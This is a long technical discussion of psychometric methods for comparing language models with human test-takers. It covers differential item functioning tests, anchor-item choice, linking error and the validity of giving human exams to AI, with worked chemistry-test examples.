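We can also use the formula to work out how unreliable the estimates would have to be to explain a low correlation. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as the 0.13 that Li and colleagues found on the USMLE, the model difficulties would need a reliability of about 0.03. The answers of 21 models would then have to contain almost no information about which questions are harder for models. This check is rough because the formula applies to Pearson correlations, but it suggests that noise isn't the main explanation.

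Noise in the model-based difficulty estimates explains even less of Kordi and colleagues' results. When they recalibrated the items on random subsets of the models, the difficulty order correlated at least 0.998 with the order from all the models. The subsets overlap with the full set, which inflates the correlation, but even a quarter of the models was more than 1,000 test-takers. Their low correlations must therefore come from the human measures or from real disagreement between humans and models.

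On the mental rotation task in LEVANTE-bench, by contrast, every model was close to chance, so differences in accuracy between items were probably mostly luck. With reliability near zero, the observed correlation would be near zero whatever the true correlation was.

### Which models are in the sample

Adding models reduces random error, but it doesn't bring the order of difficulty closer to the human one if the models share weaknesses. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* provides evidence that they do. It covers 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers correlated the probability it assigned to the correct option with the proportion of people who chose that option. They used 504 Cambridge reading questions and 549 questions in reading, US history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational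 Progress, a US school test.

The highest correlations, from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, were on Cambridge questions for intermediate learners. On the US school test, the correlations were lower and varied greatly between subjects and grades. In a second analysis using the human item curves, some models had significantly negative correlations on fourth-grade history, so they were more confident on the questions that pupils found harder. The human curves' predictions for an average pupil correlated almost perfectly with pupils' actual results, so poor human data can't explain the models' low correlations. Neither model size nor family had a clear effect, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

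Which models are in the sample can still matter. In *RIDE*, the correlation with rated difficulty fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when the researchers used only the 11 models from the Qwen family. Xiong and colleagues found that the largest models weren't always the most informative test-takers. On the USMLE, the best probabilities came from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. Weaker models may be more useful on easy tests because they are less certain of their answers, but the models differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the cause.

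The correlation above 0.8 came from a favourable case. On the algebra questions that Liu and colleagues used, the Pearson correlation between GPT-3.5's difficulties and the students' was 0.83. The human difficulties came from real answers, GPT-3.5 missed enough questions for its difficulty estimates to vary, and 150 runs made those estimates precise. But with 20 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.93, and the result applies only to GPT-3.5.

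### Why one correlation is not enough

Even with a correlation of 0.83, an item's difficulty can differ a lot between students and the model. GPT-3.5's difficulties differed from the students' by 1.90 logits (root mean square), although the questions only ranged from about −2 to 2. Linking would remove the part of this error that comes from a different zero or unit. But if the human difficulties are spread evenly over that range, a correlation of 0.83 leaves a scatter of about 0.65 logits around the best straight line. Some of this scatter is estimation error, but a real difference of that size could lower an even chance of solving a question to 34%.

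The correlation can also be high when one item's difficulty differs greatly between humans and models. Suppose 20 items have human difficulties spaced evenly from −1.9 to 1.9, and the model difficulties are identical except that one item of medium difficulty is 2 logits harder for models. The correlation is still 0.94, but a model predicted to have a 50% chance of solving that item from its human difficulty would have only a 12% chance. Measurement invariance also requires equal discriminations, which a correlation between difficulties doesn't test.

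A low correlation is just as ambiguous. Suppose 16 of the same 20 items are exactly as difficult for models as for people, but the four easiest are 3 logits harder for models. The correlation falls to 0.35, similar to what Li and colleagues found for the Cambridge and SAT questions. Random disagreement across all 20 items could produce the same figure. In the first case, researchers who identified the four items could drop them and link the scales perfectly using the other 16 as anchors, whereas in the second case no such set of anchors would exist.

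Real differences between people and models in the order of difficulty can depend on the type of question. In LEVANTE-bench, children did relatively better than models on addition and relatively worse on fractions, but the correlation for mathematics as a whole can't show this. Finding such patterns requires comparing people and models of equal ability on each item.

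## Testing single items for differences between people and models

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in success on an item between people and models of equal ability, so comparing average success rates isn't enough to detect it. If 60% of people and 85% of models solve an item, but people and models of the same ability do equally well on it, the item has no DIF. If 70% of each group solves an item but the models are much more able, the item has DIF, because the models should have done better.

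Testing agencies look for DIF to find unfair questions. For instance, a mathematics question written in difficult English can disadvantage second-language students who are as good at mathematics as their classmates. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied the same DIF tests to people and chatbots, and believe they were the first to do so.

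### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if the gap between the groups, in logits, is the same at every ability level, and non-uniform if it changes with ability. In the 2PL, a difference in difficulty alone produces uniform DIF, while a difference in discrimination produces non-uniform DIF. The table gives the chance of success on an item that has a = 1 and b = 0 for people, under two possibilities for models.

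| Ability | People | Models, uniform DIF (a = 1, b = 1) | Models, non-uniform DIF (a = 2, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

With uniform differential item functioning (DIF), the item is one logit harder for models than for people at every ability level. With non-uniform DIF, the item is easier for people at low ability levels and easier for models at high ones, so no single correction to its difficulty would remove the DIF.

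*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) separates strong measurement invariance from a weaker form, metric invariance, which requires only that each item be related to the trait equally strongly in both groups. In IRT terms, this means each item has the same discrimination in both groups, so uniform DIF violates strong invariance but not metric invariance.

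### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the most widely used DIF test in 1959, as a method for medical studies. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by their test score, compares the two groups within each band, and combines the comparisons. Suppose 100 people and 100 models answer an item as follows:

| Band | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
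|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| High scorers | 18 | 2 | 60 | 20 |

Overall, the models got 65% right and people got 58%. But people did better within each band, by 50% to 25% among low scorers and 90% to 75% among high scorers. The models lead overall only because most of them are high scorers.

The combined odds ratio is

α = Σ(people right × models wrong / N) / Σ(people wrong × models right / N)

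where N is the number of test-takers in a band and the sums run over the bands. Here that gives

α = (40 × 15/100 + 18 × 20/100) / (40 × 5/100 + 2 × 60/100) = 9.6 / 3.2 = 3

A person's odds of solving the item are three times those of a model with a similar score. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, so under the Rasch model the item is about 1.1 logits harder for models. To check whether chance could explain the result, the analyst calculates how many correct answers to expect from people if both groups were equally likely to succeed within each score band. The expected number is 51.6 and the actual number is 58, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

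The method can miss non-uniform DIF because it combines all the bands into one ratio. For the item with non-uniform DIF in the earlier table, people's odds are 2.7 times the models' at an ability of −1 but only 0.37 times at an ability of 1. If both groups had the same number of test-takers at these two levels, the combined ratio would be 1, the value expected without DIF. Wide bands can also make an item without DIF appear to have it. If the models in a band are mostly near its top and the people near its bottom, the models will do better on the item because of their higher ability.

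### The logistic regression test

Logistic regression uses each test-taker's score directly instead of sorting scores into bands:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the rest score, the number of other items the test-taker solved, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The analyst first fits the equation with R alone, then adds the group term β₂, and then the interaction term β₃. If adding β₂ improves the fit by more than chance would, the item has uniform DIF. If adding β₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

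Suppose the estimates are β₀ = −3, β₁ = 0.3, β₂ = −2 and β₃ = 0.2. At a rest score of 5, a person has an 18% chance of solving the item and a model has an 8% chance. At 10, both have a 50% chance, and at 15, the person has an 82% chance and the model 92%. β₂ by itself describes the gap at a rest score of zero, where there may be no test-takers, so Zeinfeld and colleagues report the gap at the median ability instead.

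### Two exams and six chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues used the same 22-item chemistry test and the same 931 high-school students as Strugatski and Alexandron. They also used 40 items from the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 examinees. They tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot took each test 20 times, and the researchers pooled the 120 runs for each test into one group.

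They thinned the data to about one chatbot run for every ten people and removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, they sorted the scores into up to four bands and flagged an item if the result was significant at p < 0.05 and one group's odds of a correct answer were at least 1.5 times the other's. For logistic regression, they flagged an item if p < 0.05 and McFadden's R², a measure of fit, improved by at least 0.035.

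The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam items. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test. For each of the ten chemistry items, the table shows the percentage of students and of chatbot runs that solved it, and which group each method found to have the advantage at equal ability.

| Item | Students | Chatbots | Advantage: logistic regression | Advantage: Mantel-Haenszel |
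|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 80% | Students | Chatbots |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Students | Chatbots |
| 12 | 56% | 86% | Chatbots | Students |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | Students | Chatbots |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbots | Students |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | Students | Chatbots |

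The two methods disagree on the direction of the difference for every item. They also disagree on all ten entrance-exam items that logistic regression flagged. If the results were only noise, the methods would agree about half the time.

The raw success rates support the logistic regression results. For all 17 chemistry items that the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged, it showed an advantage for the group that had done worse. DIF can run against the raw difference, as in the two-band example, but only when the groups differ greatly in ability. Here students averaged 71% on the whole test and chatbots 76%. On item 16, 92% of chatbot answers and 43% of student answers were correct, and matching on such similar total scores could hardly turn that lead into a disadvantage. The group labels were most likely switched in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis. With the labels corrected, the two methods would agree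 on the direction of all 20 items.

Zeinfeld and colleagues instead treat some of the reversals as a strength of DIF analysis, because it can find a chatbot advantage even on items where students scored higher. They also cite the disagreement between the methods as the reason for further checks.

Item 20 is missing from both lists, even though every chatbot run solved it and only 55% of students did. When one group never misses an item, the estimated odds ratio is zero or infinite, and logistic regression has no finite estimate of the group effect. The software may therefore have failed to return a usable result. This problem will occur often in tests of strong models, so such items are worth checking by hand.

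### The placebo runs

To find out how often each method flags an item by chance, the researchers replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated both analyses, 50 times for each test. Both groups then came from the same population, so every flag was a false alarm.

The Mantel-Haenszel test raised 28 false alarms in 1,100 chances on the chemistry test (2.5%) and 67 in 2,000 on the entrance exam (3.4%). Logistic regression raised none on the entrance exam and between 31 and 40 on the chemistry test, mostly on items 5, 9 and 10. Over 90% of students solved these three items, which barely correlated with the rest score.

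Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel test is too noisy to use alone. They recommend logistic regression, limited to items whose correlation with the rest score is at least 0.20, which would exclude item 5. The filter is sensible, but the case against Mantel-Haenszel is weak. Its false-alarm rates were below the 5% expected at a threshold of p < 0.05, and on the chemistry test it produced slightly fewer false alarms than logistic regression.

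The placebo also leaves out the features that make chatbots difficult to compare with people. Sixty random people have the same spread of ability as everyone else, and each is a separate test-taker. The chatbots' scores formed two clusters, and their 120 runs came from only six systems. A stricter placebo group would consist of people whose scores follow the chatbots' two-cluster pattern.

### What the flagged items have in common

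Two chemistry experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged, first separately and then together. The four items that favoured chatbots rewarded the consistent use of a rule:

- Item 12 tests a common misconception, that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions.
- Item 16 follows the amount and concentration of a dissolved substance through several steps.
- Item 17 applies conservation of mass to a whole experiment instead of only the metal in it.
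- Item 19 asks for oxidation states and the direction of electron transfer.

Items 6 and 7, which favoured students, require reading diagrams of particles in solution, including one that leaves out the solvent molecules. The experts thought items 14 and 15 depended on subtle wording. In item 15, for example, the statement that gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions" implies that the volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas. Item 14 also requires a chain of calculations from volume to mass.

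The explanation based on diagrams is the most convincing because it also fits other evidence on image questions. The one based on long calculations is weaker because item 16 also has several steps but favoured the chatbots. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they read it, and they didn't compare the flagged items with unflagged ones. If many unflagged items also contain subtle wording, then subtle wording can't explain the DIF.

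Even in ordinary testing, expert reviews of items flagged for DIF are often confusing or inconclusive. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small topics that the test was meant to cover, which the study suggests may explain the inconclusive reviews. Similarly, the chemistry diagrams are not necessarily a flaw, since reading them is part of chemistry, but they make a single chemistry score a poor basis for comparing students with chatbots.

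### Which chatbots the result describes

The analysis treats each run as a separate test-taker, so its p-values overstate the evidence about chatbots in general. It also pools two generations of chatbots, which makes the result harder to interpret. The chatbots' 48% success rate on item 6 could mean that all six solved it about half the time, or that the newer ones nearly always solved it and the older ones almost never did. In the second case, the newer chatbots would show no DIF on this item.

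Pooling can also create non-uniform DIF. If the newer chatbots score higher overall and can read diagrams that the older ones can't, success on diagram items will rise more steeply with the rest score among chatbots than among students. Logistic regression would then show an interaction between ability and group, although the real difference is between older and newer chatbots. On the entrance exam, seven of the ten flagged items had non-uniform DIF, compared with three of ten on the chemistry test. The researchers say they also validated the method on the older chatbots alone, but they don't list the items it flagged.

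The groups' abilities also overlapped poorly on the entrance exam, where people were concentrated at higher scores and the chatbots formed two clusters. Removing people outside the chatbots' range still leaves a gap between the clusters, where there are few or no chatbots to compare with people, so logistic regression relies on the assumed shape of the curve.

A rest score can also match people and chatbots who are good at different things. Suppose a student and a chatbot both solve 15 of the other 21 items, but the student misses mostly rule-based items and the chatbot misses mostly diagrams. The student is then more likely to solve the next diagram item, so that item appears to have DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of their flags may come from such differences in skills.

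Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of this kind in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They used HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, so "ability" here means the tendency to refuse. When the researchers matched models on one overall score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 items. Only one flag remained when they scored direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately, and matched models on the relevant score.

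The drop doesn't prove that the other 12 flags were false because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, the narrower scores use the same items being tested and can absorb real differences between developers. The same check would still be useful for the chemistry test, with separate rest scores for items with and without diagrams. Their method for setting the threshold is also worth copying. They simulated 5,000 sets of answers without DIF and chose a threshold at which only 5% of the sets produced any flag. Zeinfeld and colleagues tested each item at p < 0.05, so several false flags per test would be unsurprising without their extra requirements on effect size.

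### Items that models have seen in training

A model that has memorised an item's answer can solve the item without the ability the item is meant to test. People who never saw the item don't have this advantage, so the item becomes easier for models only, which is DIF by definition. If a share m of the models has memorised the answer, and a model would otherwise solve the item with probability P, the models' success rate is m + (1 − m)P. The table shows the effect when m is one half.

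| Success rate without exposure | With exposure | Apparent shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.7 |

Exposure raises a model's chance of success most when that chance would otherwise be low, so it distorts hard items the most. The increase shrinks as the model's ability rises, which makes the DIF non-uniform. In effect, exposure adds a guessing parameter that applies only to models.

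Because m + (1 − m)P is never less than P, exposure to an item can't make that item harder for models. Exposure could explain the chatbots' advantage on items 12, 16, 17 and 19, but it can't directly explain their difficulties with diagrams. It could contribute indirectly, however. If a model has memorised many of the other items, its rest score is too high, so the analyst compares it with people who are more able than it is. Any item it hasn't memorised then looks unusually hard for models. When most of a test has leaked, the analyst may therefore flag the few new items rather than the leaked ones. Deciding which items to presume free of DIF is a separate problem.

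Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer chatbots' very high scores may reflect exposure, but their design can't test this. Researchers could test it by rewording the items, or changing their numbers, and giving both versions to people and models. If the models' advantage disappears on the new version, exposure is the likely cause. People need to take both versions because rewording can change an item's difficulty.

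### Evidence from other tests

A formal test for differential item functioning (DIF) needs each person's answers, which examining bodies rarely publish. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) covers 828 items from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The researchers had only the share of candidates who chose each option, and they compared these shares with the answers of 12 configurations of four models (GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude 4.5).

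The researchers tested whether the models were just more able than people, with the same advantage in logits on every item. In a simulation of this case, the correlation between the success rates of people and models was about 0.63, but in the real results it was 0.40. The simulation also produced about 51 items that every configuration solved but fewer than half the candidates did, while the real results had 147. The models therefore didn't have a uniform advantage, though this comparison can't be used to identify which items have DIF.

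Two of the patterns match the chemistry results. After adjustment for human success rates, the models' odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on medical items with images as on other items, even when the models received the images. The models also did well on 147 items where a wrong option was the candidates' most common choice. Candidates solved 24% of these items on average and the models solved 80%, much as the chatbots avoided the misconception about table salt. But when the models made mistakes, they chose the candidates' most common wrong option 64% of the time, close to the 65% expected from how candidates' wrong answers were distributed.

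More human and model data may come from *LLMs as Math Examinees* (2026), a conference abstract that announced a DIF analysis of 300 language models on TIMSS but doesn't yet give results.

DIF is also common when the same models take a test in two languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school word problems translated from English into ten other languages. They calibrated each language separately with the 1PL and linked it to English through the quarter of items whose difficulty rank was most stable across languages. They tested the remaining items for DIF, correcting for the number of tests.

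On average across languages, 48% of the tested items had significant DIF relative to English, with a range of 34% to 63%. The average size of the shift was 1.14 logits, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24%. On Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, 32% of items had DIF.

The 48% excludes the anchor items, which the researchers chose for their stability. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all the items on the test would have it. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models may be more consistent in languages such as Swahili and Telugu, which had the most DIF on MGSM. Even so, these shifts appeared when the same models answered the same problems in different languages. A comparison between people and models changes the test-takers themselves, so an analyst has little reason to assume that most items will be free of DIF.

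## When the ability gap cannot be separated from item differences

A DIF test compares people and models of equal ability, but it estimates ability from other items on the same test, which may have DIF too. If many items do, the answers alone can't show how much of the models' advantage comes from higher ability and how much from items that are easier for them.

Suppose a test has ten formula items and ten diagram items. In the human calibration, every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, so the average person has an even chance of solving each one. The average model also has an even chance on the diagram items, but an 88% chance (log-odds of 2) on the formula items. The table shows three ways to explain these results.

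| Ability gap | Formula items: difficulty for models | Diagram items: difficulty for models | Average model's log-odds, formula | Average model's log-odds, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

With a gap of 0, models and people are equally able, and the formula items are 2 logits easier for models. With a gap of 2, the formula items have no DIF and the diagram items are 2 logits harder for models. With a gap of 1, every item has DIF. All three explanations fit the data equally well, and so does any other gap, because adding the same number to every model's ability and to every item's difficulty for models leaves the response probabilities unchanged.

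More test-takers would not determine this shift. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that if items discriminate equally well in both groups, the shift is the only thing that unlimited data would leave undetermined. But it matters for problems beyond human ability, because a problem 4 logits above the average model could be 4, 5 or 6 logits above the average person, depending on which row of the table is correct.

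### Comparing pairs of items

The data do determine how difficult items are relative to one another within each group. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, therefore define DIF for pairs of items instead of single items. For items i and j, the quantity they test is

(bᵢ − bⱼ for models) − (bᵢ − bⱼ for people)

This is −2 in every row of the table for a formula item and a diagram item, and 0 for two items of the same kind. The analyst can tell that the two kinds of item behave differently, but not which kind has the DIF.

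On the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues used, students did much better on item 6, which has a particle diagram, than on item 16, a concentration problem, while chatbots did the reverse. Based on the success rates, item 16 is about 2.7 logits harder than item 6 for students and about 2.5 logits easier for chatbots. These figures are rough because they average over test-takers of different abilities, but no choice of anchors could remove such a reversal. These two items alone are not enough to tell whether item 6 is unusually hard for chatbots or item 16 is unusually easy for them.

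*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) illustrates how much the choice of anchor items can matter, using an invented test of three arithmetic items for primary and secondary pupils. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of item 1 relative to them changes. An analyst could use items 2 and 3 as anchors because they are the largest set that agrees. Content experts might prefer item 1, a plain subtraction, because it is the only item that both groups should find easy. Both choices fit equally well, but half the secondary pupils pass the test under one and only about 10% under the other.

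They also found several groups of items in real data whose relative difficulties were stable within each group. Two samples of 12-year-olds, 424 and 572 children, took the same 15 items from an intelligence test, one on a computer and the other on paper. The relative difficulty of about 22% of the item pairs differed significantly between the samples. The items seemed to form three stable groups, of seven, three and five items. The items looked the same on screen as on paper, so we should expect relative difficulties to differ at least as much between children and language models.

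### What each remedy assumes

To get a single ability gap, the analyst has to add an assumption about the DIF. Leaked items show how much the choice matters. Suppose models are exactly as able as people, but leaked answers make some of the 20 items 2 logits easier for them. With large samples, three common methods would estimate these gaps:

| Method | Formula and diagram items | 5 of 20 items leaked | 15 of 20 items leaked |
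|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean difficulty | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Purified anchors | 0 or 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest total difference | Anything from 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct gap | Not determined | 0 | 0 |

**Equal mean difficulty.** This method gives the items the same average difficulty in both groups, as mean/sigma linking does for anchors. It is correct if the differences that favour models and those that favour people cancel out. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) warn in *Anchor Point Selection* that unbalanced DIF causes many false alarms. When 5 items have leaked, for example, the 15 clean items appear 0.5 logits harder for models than for people. Leaks can only make items easier for models, so there is no reason to expect the differences to cancel out.

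Purification starts with all the items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the analysis with the rest. If 5 items have leaked, they are 1.5 logits off in the first round and the clean items only 0.5, so removing the worst item each time eventually leaves only clean anchors. But in a large sample even 0.5 logits can be statistically significant, and a procedure that removes every flagged item at once may then discard clean items too. Halpin (2022) notes in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that the common two-stage version no longer controls false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction.

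With the formula and diagram items, all 20 are equally far off in the first round, so the first one removed is a matter of chance. If it is a formula item, the gap estimated from the remaining anchors is 0.95. The formula items are now 1.05 logits off and the diagram items 0.95, so another formula item is removed next. This continues until only diagram items remain and the estimated gap is 0. If a diagram item is removed first, the process ends with a gap of 2. In both cases, the final anchors agree perfectly. Wallin and Huang caution that a stable final set is not evidence that its items are free of DIF.

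**Robust linking.** Each item gives its own estimate of the ability gap, and robust methods are designed to find the value on which most of these estimates agree. Halpin's method treats items with DIF as outliers and gives no weight to those whose estimates are far enough from the rest. Chen and colleagues choose the gap that minimizes the total size of the item differences. When all discriminations are equal, this gap is the median of the items' estimates.

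Halpin's guarantee applies when fewer than half the items have DIF. Chen and colleagues' method is guaranteed to give the right answer if more than half the items are free of DIF and all discriminate equally, or if more than two-thirds are free of DIF and the largest discrimination is twice the smallest. It can also work with fewer DIF-free items if the DIF is balanced. For the formula and diagram items, the total at a gap of g is 10 × |2 − g| + 10 × |g|, which equals 20 for every gap from 0 to 2, so the method cannot choose among those gaps.

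A small change in the mix of items would determine the estimated gap, even though the people and models stayed the same. The estimate is 0 with eleven diagram items and nine formula items, but 2 with nine diagram items and eleven formula items. Bechger and Maris regard the belief that DIF items are a minority as an opinion that data can't confirm or refute. They also point out that the same item could have DIF in one test and not in another.

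The belief that most items are equally suitable for the groups being compared is easier to defend for ordinary exams. Strobl and colleagues note that it may seem plausible because content experts put so much work into choosing the items. But that work makes items suitable for different groups of people, and it gives little reason to think that most of them are equally suitable for language models.

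Under **partial invariance**, the analyst gives the items with the most DIF separate parameters for each group and keeps shared parameters for the others. Recent rounds of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, do this for countries. Only the shared items, which act as anchors, then contribute to the comparison of models with people. The analyst still has to decide which items to share, and in the example, the fit is equally good whether the formula items or the diagram items get separate parameters.

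A related approach, approximate invariance, lets every item differ slightly and uses a prior distribution to keep the differences small. If that prior is normal and centred on zero, it favours the gap with the smallest sum of squared differences. That sum is 20 at a gap of 1 and 40 at a gap of 0 or 2, so this approach gives the same result as assuming equal mean difficulty.

### Checking the choice of anchors

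Some methods at least make the ambiguity visible. Strobl and colleagues shift one group's item difficulties relative to the other's and calculate the Gini index, a measure of inequality, at each position. The index is high when a few items have nearly all the DIF. For the formula and diagram items, it is 0.5 at gaps of 0 and 2 and falls to 0 at a gap of 1. The analyst can see from the two equal peaks that there are two candidate links, whereas purification would produce only one.

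*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) compares the gap estimated from all items with a robust estimate that gives less weight to items with DIF. With 5 leaked items, the all-item estimate is 0.5 and the robust estimate is 0, so the analyst would know that DIF affects the result. But the comparison doesn't show whether the robust estimate is correct. With 15 leaked items, the all-item estimate is 1.5 and the robust estimate is 2, which is further from the truth.

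Better evidence has to come from outside the response table. Items written after the models were trained can't have appeared in their training data, which is a reason to use them as anchors even if they are a minority. Giving both groups reworded versions of old items can reveal the effect of exposure, but it can't show whether formula items or diagram items are the right basis for comparing people with models. When several sets of anchors are defensible, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting how the results differ between them instead of choosing the item response model that fits best.

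### Random DIF in fixed-parameter scoring

Fixed-parameter scoring can be inaccurate even if DIF does cancel out on average. Robitzsch (2024), in *Bias and Linking Error in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration*, considers a group whose item difficulties differ from the fixed ones by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ (tau). Only the group's mean ability and its standard deviation remain to be estimated. Approximating the effect of the random differences on these estimates gives

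bias ≈ k·τ²

variance ≈ v·τ² / I

where I is the number of items, and k and v depend on the items and the group's abilities. The square root of the variance is the linking error. It comes from the particular set of items and would remain even with an unlimited number of test-takers. Adding items reduces the linking error but not the bias.

Robitzsch checked the derivation by simulating a 15-item test taken by a group with a mean ability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, with 20,000 repetitions per condition. The estimates tended to be too low, especially for the standard deviation, where the bias exceeded 0.01 once τ reached 0.3. The bias in the mean exceeded 0.01 only at a τ of 0.5. This is probably because random DIF makes the items look less discriminating than their fixed parameters imply, which lowers the estimated spread of the group's abilities. Haebara and Stocking-Lord linking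 have the same bias. Robitzsch recommends mean–geometric-mean linking, which works directly with the separately estimated item parameters and is usually unbiased except in very small samples.

These biases are small, but the largest τ in the simulations was 0.6, and the differences between people and models may be larger. The linking error is probably the bigger problem. As with anchors that differ randomly, the error in the mean is roughly τ/√I for I items that are about equally informative, or 0.13 logits with 15 items and a τ of 0.5. Similarly, if a single model's item difficulties scatter around the human ones with a τ of 1, its ability estimate on an 88-item test has an additional error of about 1/√88, or 0.11 logits.

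All of this assumes that the DIF averages zero, which is the same as assuming equal mean difficulty. Robitzsch acknowledges that when the DIF is fixed instead of random, statements about bias depend on the identifying assumption the researcher chooses.

### Whether to give human tests to models at all

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues argue that models' scores on human tests should not be read as measurements of human traits. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might display a number, they write, but the robot has no pulse. A model's test score might be just as meaningless, because item parameters estimated on people may not hold for models and because the trait itself may not exist in models in the same form.

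Sühr and colleagues take their worked example from a personality questionnaire. One item is the statement that the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. For people, this item has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. This is weak evidence about models in general, because all 100 runs came from one model. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. A personality questionnaire also has no right answers, so we can't infer from this result how well a mathematics test would transfer.

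The paper's general argument is stronger than its main example, the bar exam. Human tests are validated only for people, and a high score can lead the public to trust a model with work it can't do reliably. The paper describes measurement invariance as a necessary condition for comparing groups. Violating it can leave the size of the ability gap undetermined, as with the formula and diagram items.

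However, a validated human test is still better than an unvalidated benchmark for comparing people with models. A test such as TIMSS, which Fang and colleagues used, comes with item parameters, a defined population and a record of what each item is meant to measure. Many AI benchmarks have none of these. Without answers from people, researchers can't place people on the benchmark's scale or check any item for DIF. A benchmark may not measure models fairly either. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 chemistry questions, so progress in law raises its average far more than the same progress in chemistry.

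A test designed for AI wouldn't avoid the problem either. It could measure differences between models better, but to measure how far a model is from the average person, researchers would have to give the test to people and find items that work the same way for both. Sühr and colleagues are right that a human calibration doesn't justify using a model's θ as a measurement of human ability. But it does provide a good supply of candidate anchor items, which researchers can check against models' answers.

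Those checks can reject invariance but never fully establish it. Even if every pair of items has the same relative difficulty in both groups, all the items could still be 2 logits easier for models. In practice, we would call that a 2-logit ability gap, which is reasonable if the advantage carries over to new items. For the formula and diagram items, we would expect models to have a 2-logit advantage on a new formula item and no advantage on a new diagram item, so there may be no single ability gap.

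### Several abilities instead of one

Bechger and colleagues similarly interpret clusters of items as measures of different abilities, and suggest reporting a separate group difference for each cluster instead of removing items. In the example, models are 2 logits ahead of people in formula ability and level with them in diagram ability. With two abilities, every item has the same parameters in both groups, so no item has DIF and the analyst does not have to choose between the rows of the first table. CAIMIRA applies the same idea to trivia questions.

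Each ability still needs its own anchor items, and within each cluster, ability gaps still can't be separated from item differences. If all ten formula items had leaked, the resulting higher scores would look like formula ability. Adding abilities until no DIF remains is also weak evidence that those abilities exist, since a separate ability for every item could explain any pattern of answers. The clusters are more credible if experts can predict an item's cluster from its content and new items then behave as predicted.

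The larger cost is that items no longer have a single order of difficulty. Wallin and Huang give a general form for several abilities, which for two abilities and no DIF is

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two abilities and d is its easiness. Many combinations of the two abilities give an even chance of success. If a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = −2, abilities of 2 and 0 are enough, and so are 0 and 2 or 1 and 1. When items rely on the two abilities to different degrees, their order can depend on who takes the test.

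Suppose a new formula item has a difficulty of 1 and a new diagram item has a difficulty of 0.5. The average person, with an ability of 0 on both formulas and diagrams, has a 27% chance of solving the formula item and a 38% chance of solving the diagram item. The average model, with an ability of 2 on formulas and 0 on diagrams, has a 73% chance on the formula item and the same 38% chance on the diagram item. So the formula item is harder than the diagram item for the person but easier for the model. Researchers can still rank the items by how often a chosen population solves them, but the ranking may differ for another population.

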